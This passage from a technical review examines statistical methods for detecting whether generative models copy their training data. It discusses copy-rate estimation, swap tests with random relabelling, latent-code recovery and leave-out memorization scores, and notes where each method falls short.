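The paper concludes that its algorithm detected copying at every rate. It reports that the older test detected copying at the 30% rate only with 20 cells, at 40% with five or more, and never with one. These conclusions fit a cutoff of about 0.01, although the paper mentions cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.0027.

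The p-values for the cell-based test also need a correction, because the lowest of 20 scores is often low by chance. For a perfect generator, the lowest p-value among 20 independent cells should have a median of 0.034, and the experiment gave 0.035. After correction, the value of 0.005 for 20 cells at 30% copying becomes about 0.1. At the usual 0.05 level, the corrected test detects 40% copying with any number of cells, including one, but does not detect lower rates, so the new algorithm does have an advantage at 10%, 20% and 30%.

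To get p-values for their algorithm, Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran it on 1,000 fresh training sets with a perfect generator and recorded how often the estimated copy rate was as high as the one they were testing. This required knowing $P$, which is unknown for real photographs. Someone using the algorithm on photographs could estimate the copy rate but would not know how high a rate could arise by chance.

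The paper reports these p-values but not the estimated copy rates, which may have been inaccurate. The experiment used $b=400$, so the algorithm extrapolated every small ball from one that held a fifth of the training set. In the middle of a crescent of radius 1, that larger ball has a radius of about 0.6, wide enough for the crescent to look more like a curve than a patch of the plane. Extrapolating from it with $k=2$ estimates that a ball of radius 0.02 holds about 0.02% of the real distribution, but the true figure is about 0.08%. At a copying probability of 10%, a copied point there receives 0.5% of the output. The true ratio of the ball's share of the output to its share of the real distribution is therefore about 6, below the threshold of 20, but the estimated ratio is above it. Some of the algorithm's success at 10% probably came from this extrapolation error, although the comparison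 with perfect generators means that the detection was not a false alarm.

The same calculation affects the true copy rate, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues give as 40% by construction for the generator that copies 40% of the time. But 0.08% is above $\gamma$, so in the middle of a crescent only the copies closest to their originals count. The copy rate over the whole dataset is nearer 20% under these settings. A copy rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

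### How much data the guarantee needs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the algorithm's estimate converges to the copy rate as the training set grows, if $P$ is regular. $P$ is regular if one value of $k$ applies everywhere and, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, the power law holds to within a factor of $1+\epsilon/3$ for every ball whose real probability is below some limit $p_\epsilon$. A distribution with a continuous, positive density on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface of finite extent is regular.

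With enough training points, the estimate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most $\epsilon$ above the copy rate for slightly looser values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, and at most $\epsilon$ below the rate for slightly stricter ones. The proof has to allow this leeway because a ball whose ratio is almost exactly $\lambda$ can fall on either side of the threshold. In a space of $d$ dimensions, and for $\epsilon$ up to 1, the proof's accuracy condition for $\hat P$ is

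$$n\ge\frac{888\,(d+2)}{\epsilon^2p_\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{14{,}208\,(d+2)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2p_\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $p_\epsilon=1$, the most favourable value possible, the half-moons would need about 6.6 million training points, compared with the 2,000 in the experiment. CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 pixel values each, would need about 6.9 billion. For the half-moons, the proof also requires more than a trillion generated samples even at the loosest tolerance, while the experiment used 200,000.

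These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the estimates converge much faster in practice. They regard the theorem as a convergence result because calculating a sample size from it requires knowing $p_\epsilon$. For photographs, finding $p_\epsilon$ would require knowing the scale at which the power law starts to hold.

The dimension $k$ may vary from image to image. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates for MNIST of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. If these are right, shrinking a ball's radius by 10% divides its probability by about 1,000 around a 1 and by about 9 million around a 9. Using the wrong digit's dimension would change the estimate by a factor of more than 8,000, which no reasonable $\lambda$ could compensate for.

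A detector that has only the training set and the generator needs some assumption about smoothness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a distribution spread over $2\kappa$ separate circles, where $\kappa$ can be any large number. Half of the circles are heavy, each with twice the real probability of a light one, but the detector has no information about which ones. The training set has $\kappa$ points. One generator takes $\kappa/8$ light circles that contain exactly one training point each and gives each circle about 17 times its real probability. A second generator gives the same amount of output to each of $\kappa/8$ heavy circles that also contain exactly one training point, which is only about 9 times a heavy circle's real probability.

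With $\lambda=13$, the first generator has a copy rate of at least 72% and the second has a copy rate of zero. But when the training set is large and varied enough for both generators to work as described, the two cases produce each combination of training set and generator equally often, so no detector can tell them apart. A reliable detector needs more than $\kappa$ training points, and because $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number is enough for every distribution. In terms of smoothness, the number needed grows at least in proportion to $1/p_\epsilon$.

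A held-out set would help in this example. If the chosen circles were heavy, about twice as many of $\kappa$ new points would fall in them than otherwise. The training set can't provide this information because each generator's choice of circles depended on it.

### Use on real data

Later researchers seem to have used the definition more than the algorithm. Ross and colleagues adopt the definition but call the algorithm intractable for a model such as Stable Diffusion, whose training set contains billions of images. They prove that a model meets the definition, for any $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, if its output around a training point varies in fewer directions than the real data do. If the output varies in $k_Q$ directions and the data in $k_P$, halving a ball's radius multiplies the ratio of $Q(B)$ to $P(B)$ by about $2^{k_P-k_Q}$, so the ratio exceeds any threshold once the ball is small enough.

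Ross and colleagues point out that the definition excludes data-driven memorization, because a perfect model has a copy rate of zero even if it reproduces an image that recurs in the source. The algorithm could still flag that model. If the training set contains fewer than $b$ duplicates of the image, the algorithm extrapolates from a larger ball and underestimates how common the image is. This is an error under the definition, although a copyright holder might welcome it.

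For tables of personal records, *Data Plagiarism Index* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2024) replaces the extrapolation with a reference set of real records that were not used to train the model. The index for a training record is the number of synthetic records divided by the number of reference records among its nearest neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, eight of ten neighbours are synthetic, which gives an index of 4, and the paper calls this serious data-copying. But with equal numbers of synthetic and reference records, even a perfect model would give 5.5% of training records at least eight synthetic neighbours. The paper's membership test is more convincing, because it also computes the index for held-out records and checks whether training records score higher.

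Ward and colleagues applied the index to a diffusion model trained on census records. The highest 1% of scores included an outlying group of married, white, middle-aged people with high capital gains. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image models. As the training set grows, copying disappears from dense regions of the real data before sparse ones, so the same model can copy in one region and generate new images in another. This supports defining copying point by point. Unfortunately, the algorithm has to extrapolate from the widest balls in sparse regions.

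Majhi and Bagchi counted which training images small diffusion models had copied, using a distance threshold rather than a ratio of probabilities to identify copies. They drew 500 samples from each model. A model trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images produced 401 copies of 128 different images, and one trained on 500 images produced 103 copies of 74 different images. Two models trained on 1,000 images produced two and six copies, and models trained on 2,000 or more produced none. The number of different images copied shows how widely copying spreads through the training set, which the copy rate alone does not.

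### Copies through a colour filter

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses one kind of copying. If a generator applies a colour filter to its training photographs, or converts them to black and white, anyone who compared its output with the training set would recognise the pictures. But the altered versions lie far from the originals in pixel space, so the small balls around the training images stay empty and the copy rate is zero, however many photographs the generator copied.

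A copy-detection network could catch some of these filtered copies. Across five datasets, the network in *LCMem* (2025) detected 69.6% of degraded copies, compared with 56.9% for the best alternative. It detected only 20.6% of degraded new images of people who appear in the training set.

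## What a model that copies nothing should score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to know the real distribution to attach p-values to their copy rates. Meehan and colleagues avoid this by comparing $Z_U$ with a standard normal distribution, which is centred on zero. Majhi and Bagchi argue that zero is the wrong baseline for detecting copies, since a model that copies nothing can score very far from it.

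### Near the training set without having seen it

The example uses real data from a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, with 200 training points and 200 held-out points. Three hypothetical models each draw 500 points from a Gaussian of width $s$ and never use the training set. A fourth model copies 20% of its points from the training set, adding a little noise, and draws the rest from the real distribution. On average, a held-out point is 2.14 from its nearest training point.

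| Model | Mean distance to $T$ | $Z_U$ | Swap test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.7$, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| $s=1$, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| $s=1.3$, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| $s=1$, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The model with $s=0.7$ keeps its output near the centre, where real data are densest. The average squared distance between two real points is 20, but between one of this model's points and a real point it is 14.9. The model's points are therefore nearer to real data, whether or not those data were used for training. A generated point is farther from $T$ than a held-out point only about 26% of the time, which makes $Z_U$ more extreme than it is for the model that does copy. Majhi and Bagchi prove that $Z_U$ for such a model falls without limit as the samples grow, so collecting more data makes the problem worse.

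The earlier test is valid for its own null hypothesis, that a generated point is farther from $T$ than a held-out point half the time. That hypothesis is false for the concentrated model, so the test correctly rejects it, and under the 2020 definition the model even counts as data-copying. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the model has reproduced training examples. Researchers still make this mistake. Pu and colleagues, for instance, treat any $Z_U$ below zero as evidence of memorization.

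*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* had raised a similar objection in 2023 after its experiment with five cluster centres. It attributed the problem to the test, which never measures how far generated points are from the held-out set.

### The swap test

A model that has not memorized its training images may still generate images of the same general kind, but these should not tend to be closer to the training images than to other images from the same source. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) applied this idea to tables of personal records. It computes the share of synthetic records that are nearer to a training record than to any record in an equally large held-out set, and takes a share near 50% as evidence that the two sets are interchangeable. This leaves open how far from 50% the share must be to show that they are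 not.

Majhi and Bagchi's swap test shows what a model that copies nothing should score on this share or on any other measure $S$ of how much more the generated samples resemble $T$ than $H$.

1. Compute $S$ with the true labels, "training" and "held-out".
2. Pool the two sets of real images and relabel them at random, keeping the sets the same size as before.
3. Recompute $S$ with the new labels. The generated samples stay as they are.
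4. Repeat the last two steps $B$ times, and count the relabellings for which $S$ is at least as large as it was with the true labels.
5. Add 1 to that count and divide by $B+1$ to get the p-value.

With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The value of 0.0005 in the table came from 1,999 relabellings.

Suppose there are six real images, A to F, and the model trained on A, B and C. Of ten generated samples, four have A as their nearest real image, three have B, and C, D and E have one each. The share nearest to a training image is 80%. If each sample were an independent coin flip, the probability of a share this high would be 0.055. But there are 20 ways to label three of the six images as training images, and three of those labelings give a share of at least 80%, so the p-value is 0.15. The samples are weaker evidence than ten coin flips because seven of them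 depend on the labels of two images.

The test is exact, meaning that its false-alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level. If the generated samples do not depend on the labels, the true labelling is equivalent to another random labelling. The true value of $S$ is then equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it lands in the top ten at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of images or dimensions and requires no normal approximation. It also holds for a model that is unusually close to all real data. The concentrated Gaussian, for example, is as near to $H$ as to $T$, so relabelling barely changes its score.

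### Why the split must be random

The argument requires that $T$ and $H$ differ only in whether they were used in training. Randomly splitting one pool of images into a set to train on and a set to keep for the test guarantees this. Privacy auditors choose at random which records to insert into a training set for the same reason.

Without a random split, the training and held-out sets can differ systematically. If the held-out photographs came from a different camera, a model's samples could be nearer to the training set just because the model had learned the look of the training camera's pictures. Removing near-duplicates from the held-out set, as was done for CIFAR-10.1, would have the same effect. The p-value would then reflect the mismatch as well as any copying, and more relabellings would not correct this.

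Majhi and Bagchi ran into this problem with the image generator Stable Diffusion, for which no random split exists. They used 61 images that the model was known to have memorized as the training set, and 61 training images that it had not memorized as the held-out set. They then tested pictures generated from 2,396 unrelated captions. None of these pictures was a copy, but the swap test with $Z_U$ still rejected for all five choices of held-out images, because the pictures happened to lie closer to the memorized images than the held-out images did. The test did not reject with other measures, but Majhi and Bagchi point out that this doesn't prove the two sets matched.

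An outside auditor therefore depends on the developer having set aside a random held-out set before training.

### Counting only near-duplicates

A rejection by the swap test shows that the output depends on which images were in the training set. This is overfitting, but the model may not have copied any of them. For example, consider a Gaussian in $k$ dimensions, fitted by centring it at the average of $T$. Its samples are all new points from a smooth distribution, so it cannot reproduce the training data, yet their average is closer to the average of $T$ than to that of $H$. Let $S$ be the squared distance from the samples' average to the average of $H$, minus the squared distance to the average of $T$. If the generated set is large, the true labels score about $\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations above the relabelled average, whatever the size of $T$. With 25 dimensions, that is five standard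 deviations.

To detect reproduction, $S$ must depend only on copies. Majhi and Bagchi set a cutoff $r_0$ at a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. They count the generated samples within $r_0$ of a training image and subtract the number within $r_0$ of a held-out image. A general tendency for samples to fall closer to training images than to held-out ones hardly affects this difference, because it seldom brings a sample within $r_0$ of any real image.

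They also recommend a topological version. Let $N_T(r)$ be the number of different training images that have a generated sample within distance $r$, and $N_H(r)$ the same number for held-out images. When copies are clearly separate from everything else, the topological measure equals

$$\int_0^{r_0}\big(N_T(r)-N_H(r)\big)\,dr,$$

so it adds up the results for every cutoff from zero to $r_0$. In practice it draws a ball of radius $r$ around every generated and every real image and counts the separate regions where the two kinds of ball overlap. The computation becomes very slow in many dimensions, so Majhi and Bagchi first reduce each image to the five directions in which the images vary most.

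The topological version can show whether a model copies many training images or only a few. In an artificial test, one set of samples contained copies of 100 different images and another contained 20 copies each of five images. In both sets, 59.2% of samples were nearest to a training image, but the number of overlap regions, after subtracting the number for held-out images, was 92 for the first set and 10 for the second.

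### Twenty-nine generators

Majhi and Bagchi compared these measures on 16 small diffusion models and 13 GANs and VAEs, all trained on CIFAR-10 or subsets of it. They drew 500 samples from each and called a sample a copy if it was within $r_0$ of a training image in pixel distance. At least a fifth of the samples were copies for each of four diffusion models, which were trained on 100 to 500 images. Another 24 generators copied essentially nothing, with at most six copies each. The remaining diffusion model, with 24 copies, fit neither group.

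Every measure detected all four reproducing models. The table shows how many other models each measure flagged at the 0.05 level. For all but three models, the held-out images were training images the model had never used. Those three were trained on the full dataset, which left no unused images.

| Measure | Standard of comparison | Diffusion models flagged (of 11) | GANs and VAEs flagged (of 13) |
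|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | normal distribution | 6 | 4 |
| $Z_U$ | relabelling | 4 | 1 |
| $C_T$ | relabelling | 4 | 0 |
| Share nearest to a training image | relabelling | 4 | 3 |
| Topological, all distances | relabelling | 1 | 1 |
| Topological, up to $r_0$ | relabelling | 1 | 0 |
| Count of near-duplicates | relabelling | 0 | 0 |

At this level, 24 tests should give 1.2 false alarms on average, so one flagged model is no surprise, but ten is far too many. Ten were flagged because the score to expect when the labels mean nothing differs between models. This baseline, the average $Z_U$ over random labellings, ranged from −10.8 for diffusion models trained on 200 images to +14.8 for one GAN. The diffusion models' samples were closer to all real images than real images are to each other, and the GAN's were farther away. No fixed number can therefore serve as the score of a model that copies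 nothing. Comparing every score with zero can flag models that don't copy, and it can also miss copying, since a GAN that starts from +14.8 could copy a good deal before its $Z_U$ fell below zero.

These figures may not apply to every use of the earlier test. Majhi and Bagchi computed $Z_U$ from five summary directions of the pixel values, whereas Meehan and colleagues used features from trained networks. A model's samples might be less uniformly near or far when distances are measured using those features.

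The near-duplicate count's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because almost the same rule determined which models counted as copying. A model with no samples within $r_0$ of a training image could hardly fail a test that counts such samples. The comparison with the nearest-neighbour share is still informative, because the share flagged seven models that the count did not, with no cases of the reverse. If the two measures were equally likely to flag models that copy nothing, a split as uneven as seven to none would have a probability of 0.016. So the share, unlike the count, responds to something other than near-exact copies.

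Using images from CIFAR-10's own test set as the held-out images changed some of the results. $Z_U$ then flagged 12 models against the normal distribution and $C_T$ flagged six under relabelling, while the nearest-neighbour share and the count flagged as many as before.

### The thirteen GANs and VAEs

The seven GANs and six VAEs were small, with 1.2 million parameters in each generator or decoder. None of their 6,500 samples was a copy. The table shows the swap test's p-values when the held-out images come from CIFAR-10's test set.

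| Model | Training images | Share nearest to $T$ | $Z_U$ | Topological, all distances | Topological, up to $r_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 50 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.555 |
| GAN | 100 | 0.111 | 0.390 | 0.235 | 0.540 |
| GAN | 200 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| GAN, second run | 200 | 0.501 | 0.052 | 0.275 | 1.000 |
| GAN | 500 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.635 | 0.990 |
| GAN | 1,000 | 0.163 | 0.263 | 0.110 | 0.950 |
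| GAN | 50,000 | 0.110 | 0.428 | 0.960 | 0.485 |
| VAE | 200 | 0.028 | 0.238 | 0.025 | 0.965 |
| VAE, second run | 200 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.620 |
| VAE | 500 | 0.037 | 0.196 | 0.940 | 0.675 |
| VAE | 1,000 | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.815 | 0.510 |
| VAE | 2,000 | 0.236 | 0.307 | 0.635 | 0.175 |
| VAE | 50,000 | 0.281 | 0.503 | 0.855 | 0.145 |

The GAN trained on 50 images shows most clearly how overfitting differs from reproduction. Of its 500 samples, 83.6% were nearer to a training image than to a held-out one, but none came within $r_0$ of a training image. Treating the samples as independent would greatly overstate the evidence for overfitting, since 83.6% would then be 15 standard deviations above one half. The swap test gives a p-value of 0.011, about what one would expect if the nearest neighbours of all 500 samples were roughly a dozen real images.

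A p-value of 0.011 isn't conclusive for one model out of thirteen, since the smallest of thirteen p-values would be that low by chance about 13% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the group, because 11 of the 13 models have a p-value below one half for the nearest-neighbour share. That would happen only about 1% of the time if the models had no bias towards their training images and the tests were independent. The tests were not fully independent, because the models shared some real images. Still, it is likely that small GANs and VAEs often have a slight bias towards their training data without reproducing any of it.

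This kind of bias can precede copying. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generated samples can become unusually similar to the training data well before they nearly reproduce any example, while the model's loss on test data is still improving. The nearest-neighbour share is therefore the better measure of whether a model depends too much on its training set, while the near-duplicate count is better for detecting leaked photographs.

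Majhi and Bagchi attribute the absence of copies to the models' objectives. They argue that a diffusion model reaches the exact minimum of its objective by storing its training points, while a GAN only has to match a distribution. But a GAN's objective doesn't rule out copying, so the limits of the networks and their training are a more likely explanation. The diffusion models in the comparison also had about three times as many parameters as the GAN generators and VAE decoders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

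The finding of no copies is also weakest for the two models trained on all 50,000 images, because Majhi and Bagchi compared samples with at most 2,000 training images. If the large GAN had copied 10% of the time, about 50 of its 500 samples would have been copies, but the comparison would have included the originals of only about two.

### How many copies it takes

Majhi and Bagchi measured the power of each test by planting copies in the output of a diffusion model that was trained on 5,000 images and had produced no copies itself. They replaced 5, 10 or 50 of its 500 samples with slightly noisy copies of different training images, then compared the result with 1,000 training images and 1,000 images not used in training. They repeated each test five times at two noise levels.

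With 10 copies, both the near-duplicate count and the topological version rejected in all five repetitions. With five copies, the count rejected in four repetitions at the lower noise level and three at the higher one, while the topological version rejected in three at the lower level and all five at the higher one. The nearest-neighbour share and $Z_U$ needed 50 copies to reject in four or five repetitions. Five repetitions give only a rough estimate, since a test that detects copying 55% of the time would detect it in all five about one time in twenty.

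The share has less power than the count because a sample from a model that doesn't copy is already nearest to a training image about half the time. Replacing 10 samples with copies therefore raises the share by only one percentage point, while chance would move it by 2.2 points even if the samples were independent. The same 10 copies stand out in the count because it starts near zero.

Copies of five different training images are close to the fewest that any such test could detect. If a model copies $k$ different training images, random relabelling puts all $k$ in the training group with a probability of about $1/2^k$, and the score is then as high as with the true labels. The p-value is therefore about 0.031 at best for five images and 0.063 for four. It depends on how many different images the model copies, regardless of how often it repeats each one. If half of a GAN's output were the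 same training photograph and it copied nothing else, the p-value would be about 0.5, although anyone looking at the samples would notice the repetition. A single leaked photograph calls for a direct search, using distance rules for individual samples.

The results also depend on the cutoff. Majhi and Bagchi set it at 0.25 of the typical spacing, then tried values from 0.15 to 0.5 on six generators with borderline results. The simple count's result changed for three of them. At 0.15 it missed the reproducing model trained on 500 images, and at 0.5 it flagged two models that reproduced essentially nothing. The topological version's result changed for two, but it detected the reproducing model at every cutoff. Its main advantages over the simple count are that it depends less on the cutoff and can count different images. Majhi and Bagchi don't claim that it is better at avoiding false alarms.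 Anyone using either measure should choose the cutoff before seeing the results.

### Training and held-out sets of different sizes

If a model copies nothing, the share of its samples nearest to a training image should be 50% only when the training and held-out sets are the same size. Developers usually train on most of their data. With 80% of the data in the training set, 80% of the model's samples will have a training image as their nearest neighbour, because there are more training images than held-out ones.

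The effect of set size on distances depends on the dimension. If the data vary in $k$ directions, the typical distance to the nearest of $n$ points scales as $n^{-1/k}$. A training set four times the size of the held-out set would make the typical training distance half the held-out one in two dimensions, and 93% of it in twenty. In *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) warn that the ratio of training to held-out distance can fall below 1 even for a model that generalizes well. They had split their brain measurements 80/20, so they reduced the training set to the size of the held-out set, matching people by age and sex. The share of samples nearer to the training data than to the held-out data was then 0.498 and 0.500 for their two diffusion models.

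*Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) does the same for MNIST, cutting the 50,000 training images to 10,000 to match the size of the test set. This removes the bias, but it also removes the originals of about four in five copied images.

The alternative is to keep all the data and change the expected share. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) sets the expected share to the training set's share of all the real records. It tested CTGAN and TVAE, a GAN and a VAE for tables. On a set of financial records with 90% in the training set, their shares were 0.901 and 0.895, close to the 0.9 expected of models that copy nothing. Judged against 50%, both would have seemed to copy heavily. Keeping all the data also makes copying easier to detect. With a 90/10 split and independent samples, the same rate of copying moves the share about three times as many standard deviations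 from its expected value as it would after cutting the training set to match the held-out set.

Correcting the expected share doesn't show how far a model's share can vary from it by chance. If most of a model's samples have the same few nearest neighbours, the labels of those few records can move the share a long way in either direction. This may explain TVAE's results on two datasets, each with 70% of its records in the training set. Its share was 0.935 on DNA records, which looks like strong overfitting, but 0.546 on a set of only 174 handwriting records, and a model has no obvious reason to avoid its own training data. TVAE's samples matched the real data very poorly on both datasets, which makes this explanation plausible. Randomly relabelling the records while keeping the 70/30 split would show whether 0.935 is unusual.

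$Z_U$ avoids this bias altogether, because it measures the distances of both generated and held-out points to the same training set.

### Enough data will reject any fitted model

A perfect model is also an unrealistic standard because no model fitted to a finite training set can pass a test of exact equality between $Q$ and $P$ once the test set is large enough. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) show this in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*. They fitted a Gaussian to training data drawn from a standard Gaussian, so the model had the right form and only its mean and width had to be estimated. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training points, the model passed on a small set of new data but failed once the test set grew larger than the training set.

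A mean fitted to $N$ training points is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and a test set of $M$ points can measure the mean to within about $1/\sqrt{M}$. If the test set is 100 times larger than the training set, a typical error in the fitted mean is ten times the sampling error in the test mean. A better network or longer training cannot remove the error in the fitted mean, because it comes from the training data.

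Badaracco and colleagues test whether some model within the fitted model's margin of error is exactly right, instead of whether the fitted model itself is. With this change, the median p-value in the Gaussian example stayed near 0.5 for test sets of up to a million points. The method requires a model whose margin of error can be calculated, so they use mixtures of Gaussians. When they estimated the margin from an ensemble of neural networks instead, it was too small for large test sets. No such margin is currently available for GANs and VAEs.

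$Z_U$ has the same problem when it is compared with a normal distribution centred on zero, because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough data. The effect size, such as the percentage of pairs or the number of images copied, is therefore more useful than the p-value alone.

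## What samples alone leave hidden

Majhi and Bagchi tested thirteen small GANs and VAEs and found no copies, but they drew only 500 samples from each. If a model outputs a copy once in 10,000 draws, 500 samples will contain no copies about 95% of the time. In general, if a share $p$ of the output consists of copies, $n$ independent samples contain none with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Copies in the output | Chance that 500 samples contain none | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one |
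|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 3,000,000 |

By the same formula, a model that copies 0.6% of the time still has a 5% chance of producing 500 samples with no copies. A million images from that model would include about 6,000 copies. Finding no copies in 100,000 samples, the most that Stein and colleagues drew from any model, lowers the limit on the copying rate to about 1 in 33,000.

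Finding a copy of one particular training image takes many more samples than finding a copy of any training image. If a model copies once in 10,000 draws and spreads its copies evenly over 50,000 training images, each image appears on average once in 500 million draws. Someone looking for their own photograph would need about 1.5 billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Larger samples reveal more copies only of the kinds that the detector can recognise, so altered copies remain as hard to find as before. Larger samples also contain more chance resemblances to training images, so the comparison with held-out images is still necessary.

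Researchers with more than a batch of samples can investigate a given image even if no copy of it appears in the batch. They can search the generator for the image, retrain the model without it, or use the model or its output to test whether the image was used in training.

### Searching a generator for a known image

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, reversed the usual nearest-neighbour check. They took a real image $y$ and searched for the latent code whose output came closest to it:

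$$z^*(y)=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-y\|^2.$$

The search starts from a random code and follows gradients through the generator $G$, usually for about 50 steps. A generator that has stored its training images should reconstruct them more accurately than validation images, which it never saw. Webster and colleagues took the median error on each set, $e_T$ for training and $e_V$ for validation, and computed the relative gap $(e_V-e_T)/e_V$. They also compared the full error distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and counted a p-value below 0.01 as overfitting.

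They compared three ordinary GANs (DCGAN, MESCH and PGGAN) with models that learn partly or wholly by reconstructing particular images. GLO gives each training image a fixed random code and trains a generator to turn the code into the image, with no discriminator. AEGAN is an autoencoder with a discriminator added. CycleGAN translates an image into another style and back, and is trained partly to recover the original image. The table shows the results for face photographs from CelebA-HQ.

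| Model | Training images | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| MESCH | 26,000 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 97% | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| AEGAN | 128 | 90% | below 0.001 |
| AEGAN | 8,192 | 16% | below 0.001 |
| AEGAN | 26,000 | 1.9% | 0.13 |
| CycleGAN | 256 | 47.5% | below 0.001 |
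| CycleGAN | 4,096 | 26% | below 0.001 |

Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs but detectable in the hybrids. However, they trained the GANs only on large datasets, because they could not get good results from small ones, and GLO and AEGAN also showed no significant gap when trained on 26,000 images. The results therefore show the effect of training-set size more clearly than any advantage of GANs.

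The hybrids' gaps could also come from their encoders. For AEGAN and CycleGAN, Webster and colleagues used the models' own reconstructions instead of the search, so an encoder that handles unfamiliar images badly would produce a gap even if the generator had memorized nothing. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with the ELBO. GLO has no encoder, so its gap is better evidence of memorization in the generator. FID did not detect that memorization, since it was about the same against training and validation images.

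The search can fail, which would raise both errors and could hide a gap between them. Running it on a generator's own samples tests for this, because each sample has a code that reproduces it exactly. The search failed on every image from a PGGAN trained on bedrooms, and Webster and colleagues left such networks out of the analysis. For MESCH, a single search found a plausible match for about two-thirds of real images, and ten restarts raised this to at least 98%.

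Latent recovery can find an image that the generator would almost never output by chance, but summary statistics of the recovery errors are much less sensitive. The median hardly changes if only a few images are memorized. With 2,000 images in each set, a significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov result at the 0.01 level requires a difference of about five percentage points between the cumulative distributions, so about 5% of the training images would have to be memorized. Looking for individual training images with exceptionally small recovery errors would be more sensitive.

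### Whether the model would ever output the reconstruction

A code that reproduces an image matters in practice to people who receive only samples if the model is likely to draw that code. *Out-of-Sample Testing for GANs* (Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz, 2019) examined this with a method called EvalGAN, which searches for the code that best reproduces each image. On CIFAR-10, the GAN reproduced test images as well as training images, but nearly all the best codes were ones it would never draw. They were much longer than random Gaussian codes, whose squared length is close to their number of dimensions.

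EvalGAN therefore repeats the search with the code's squared length capped at its number of dimensions. This made reconstructions noticeably worse for high-dimensional codes, on both training and test images. EvalGAN also estimates how likely the model is to output each reconstruction by adding noise to the code until the picture changes too much. If noise of width $\sigma$ can be added in all $k$ directions before that happens, the picture's probability is roughly proportional to $\sigma^k$.

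With 256-dimensional codes, the tolerated width differed by a factor of four among 20 images, which makes the most probable reconstruction about $10^{154}$ times as likely as the least probable. A 10% error in one width changes this ratio by a factor of about 40 billion, so such ratios are unreliable. The probability estimates had similar distributions for training and test images, so this GAN did not seem to give its training images higher probability. It over-represented images with simple textures and plain backgrounds, which is different from copying training images.

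A generator can store a training image that it has a negligible chance of producing. Someone who publishes only samples can tolerate this, but anyone who receives the generator's weights can search for the image.

### Training again without the example

Both searches examine a finished model. As mentioned earlier, van den Burg and Williams define memorization by how the model would have differed without a particular example. For a training example $x_i$ and a training procedure $A$, their score is

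$$M_i=\log P_A(x_i\mid T)-\log P_A(x_i\mid T\setminus\{x_i\}),$$

where $P_A$ is the density at $x_i$, averaged over the random choices made in training. A score of 10 means that including the example makes its own density about 22,000 times higher.

Computing this exactly would require retraining the model for every example. Instead, van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one part. They repeated this with ten random splits, for 100 models in total. Each image was used to train 90 of the models and held out from the other ten. Its score is the log of its average density under the 90 minus the log of its average density under the ten.

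On MNIST, a VAE trained with a low learning rate had no gap between training and test loss, yet one image had a memorization score of about 80. Its log density was −178 nats when training left it out and −97 when training included it, about average for images of the same digit. At a higher learning rate, large scores appeared before the gap did. Stopping training when the gap opens would therefore be too late to prevent this kind of memorization.

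Models can strongly memorize typical images as well as improbable outliers. Van den Burg and Williams found that, of the 5% of CelebA images with the highest memorization scores, more than half had log densities in the central 90% of the range when they were in the training set. Some of the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images also looked ordinary.

On CelebA, the memorization score did not correlate strongly with a nearest-neighbour measure of copying. The measure divides each training image's distance to the nearest validation image by its distance to the nearest generated image, using equal numbers of validation and generated images. A ratio above 1 means the generated image is closer, which suggests copying.

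Sampling explains part of this disagreement. If a model spread its samples evenly among the neighbourhoods of 60,000 training digits, only about one sample in 60,000 would land near any given digit. A modest batch would therefore usually include no samples near a particular digit, even if the model produced such samples only because it had trained on that digit. The ratio also relied on pixel distances, which miss altered copies.

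But some of a high score may come from the VAE's encoder. Van den Burg and Williams estimated densities by importance sampling, and Wu and colleagues found an error in such an estimate for unfamiliar images that was twice the size of the 80-nat score. Refitting the encoder, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help separate the encoder's contribution from the rest of the score.

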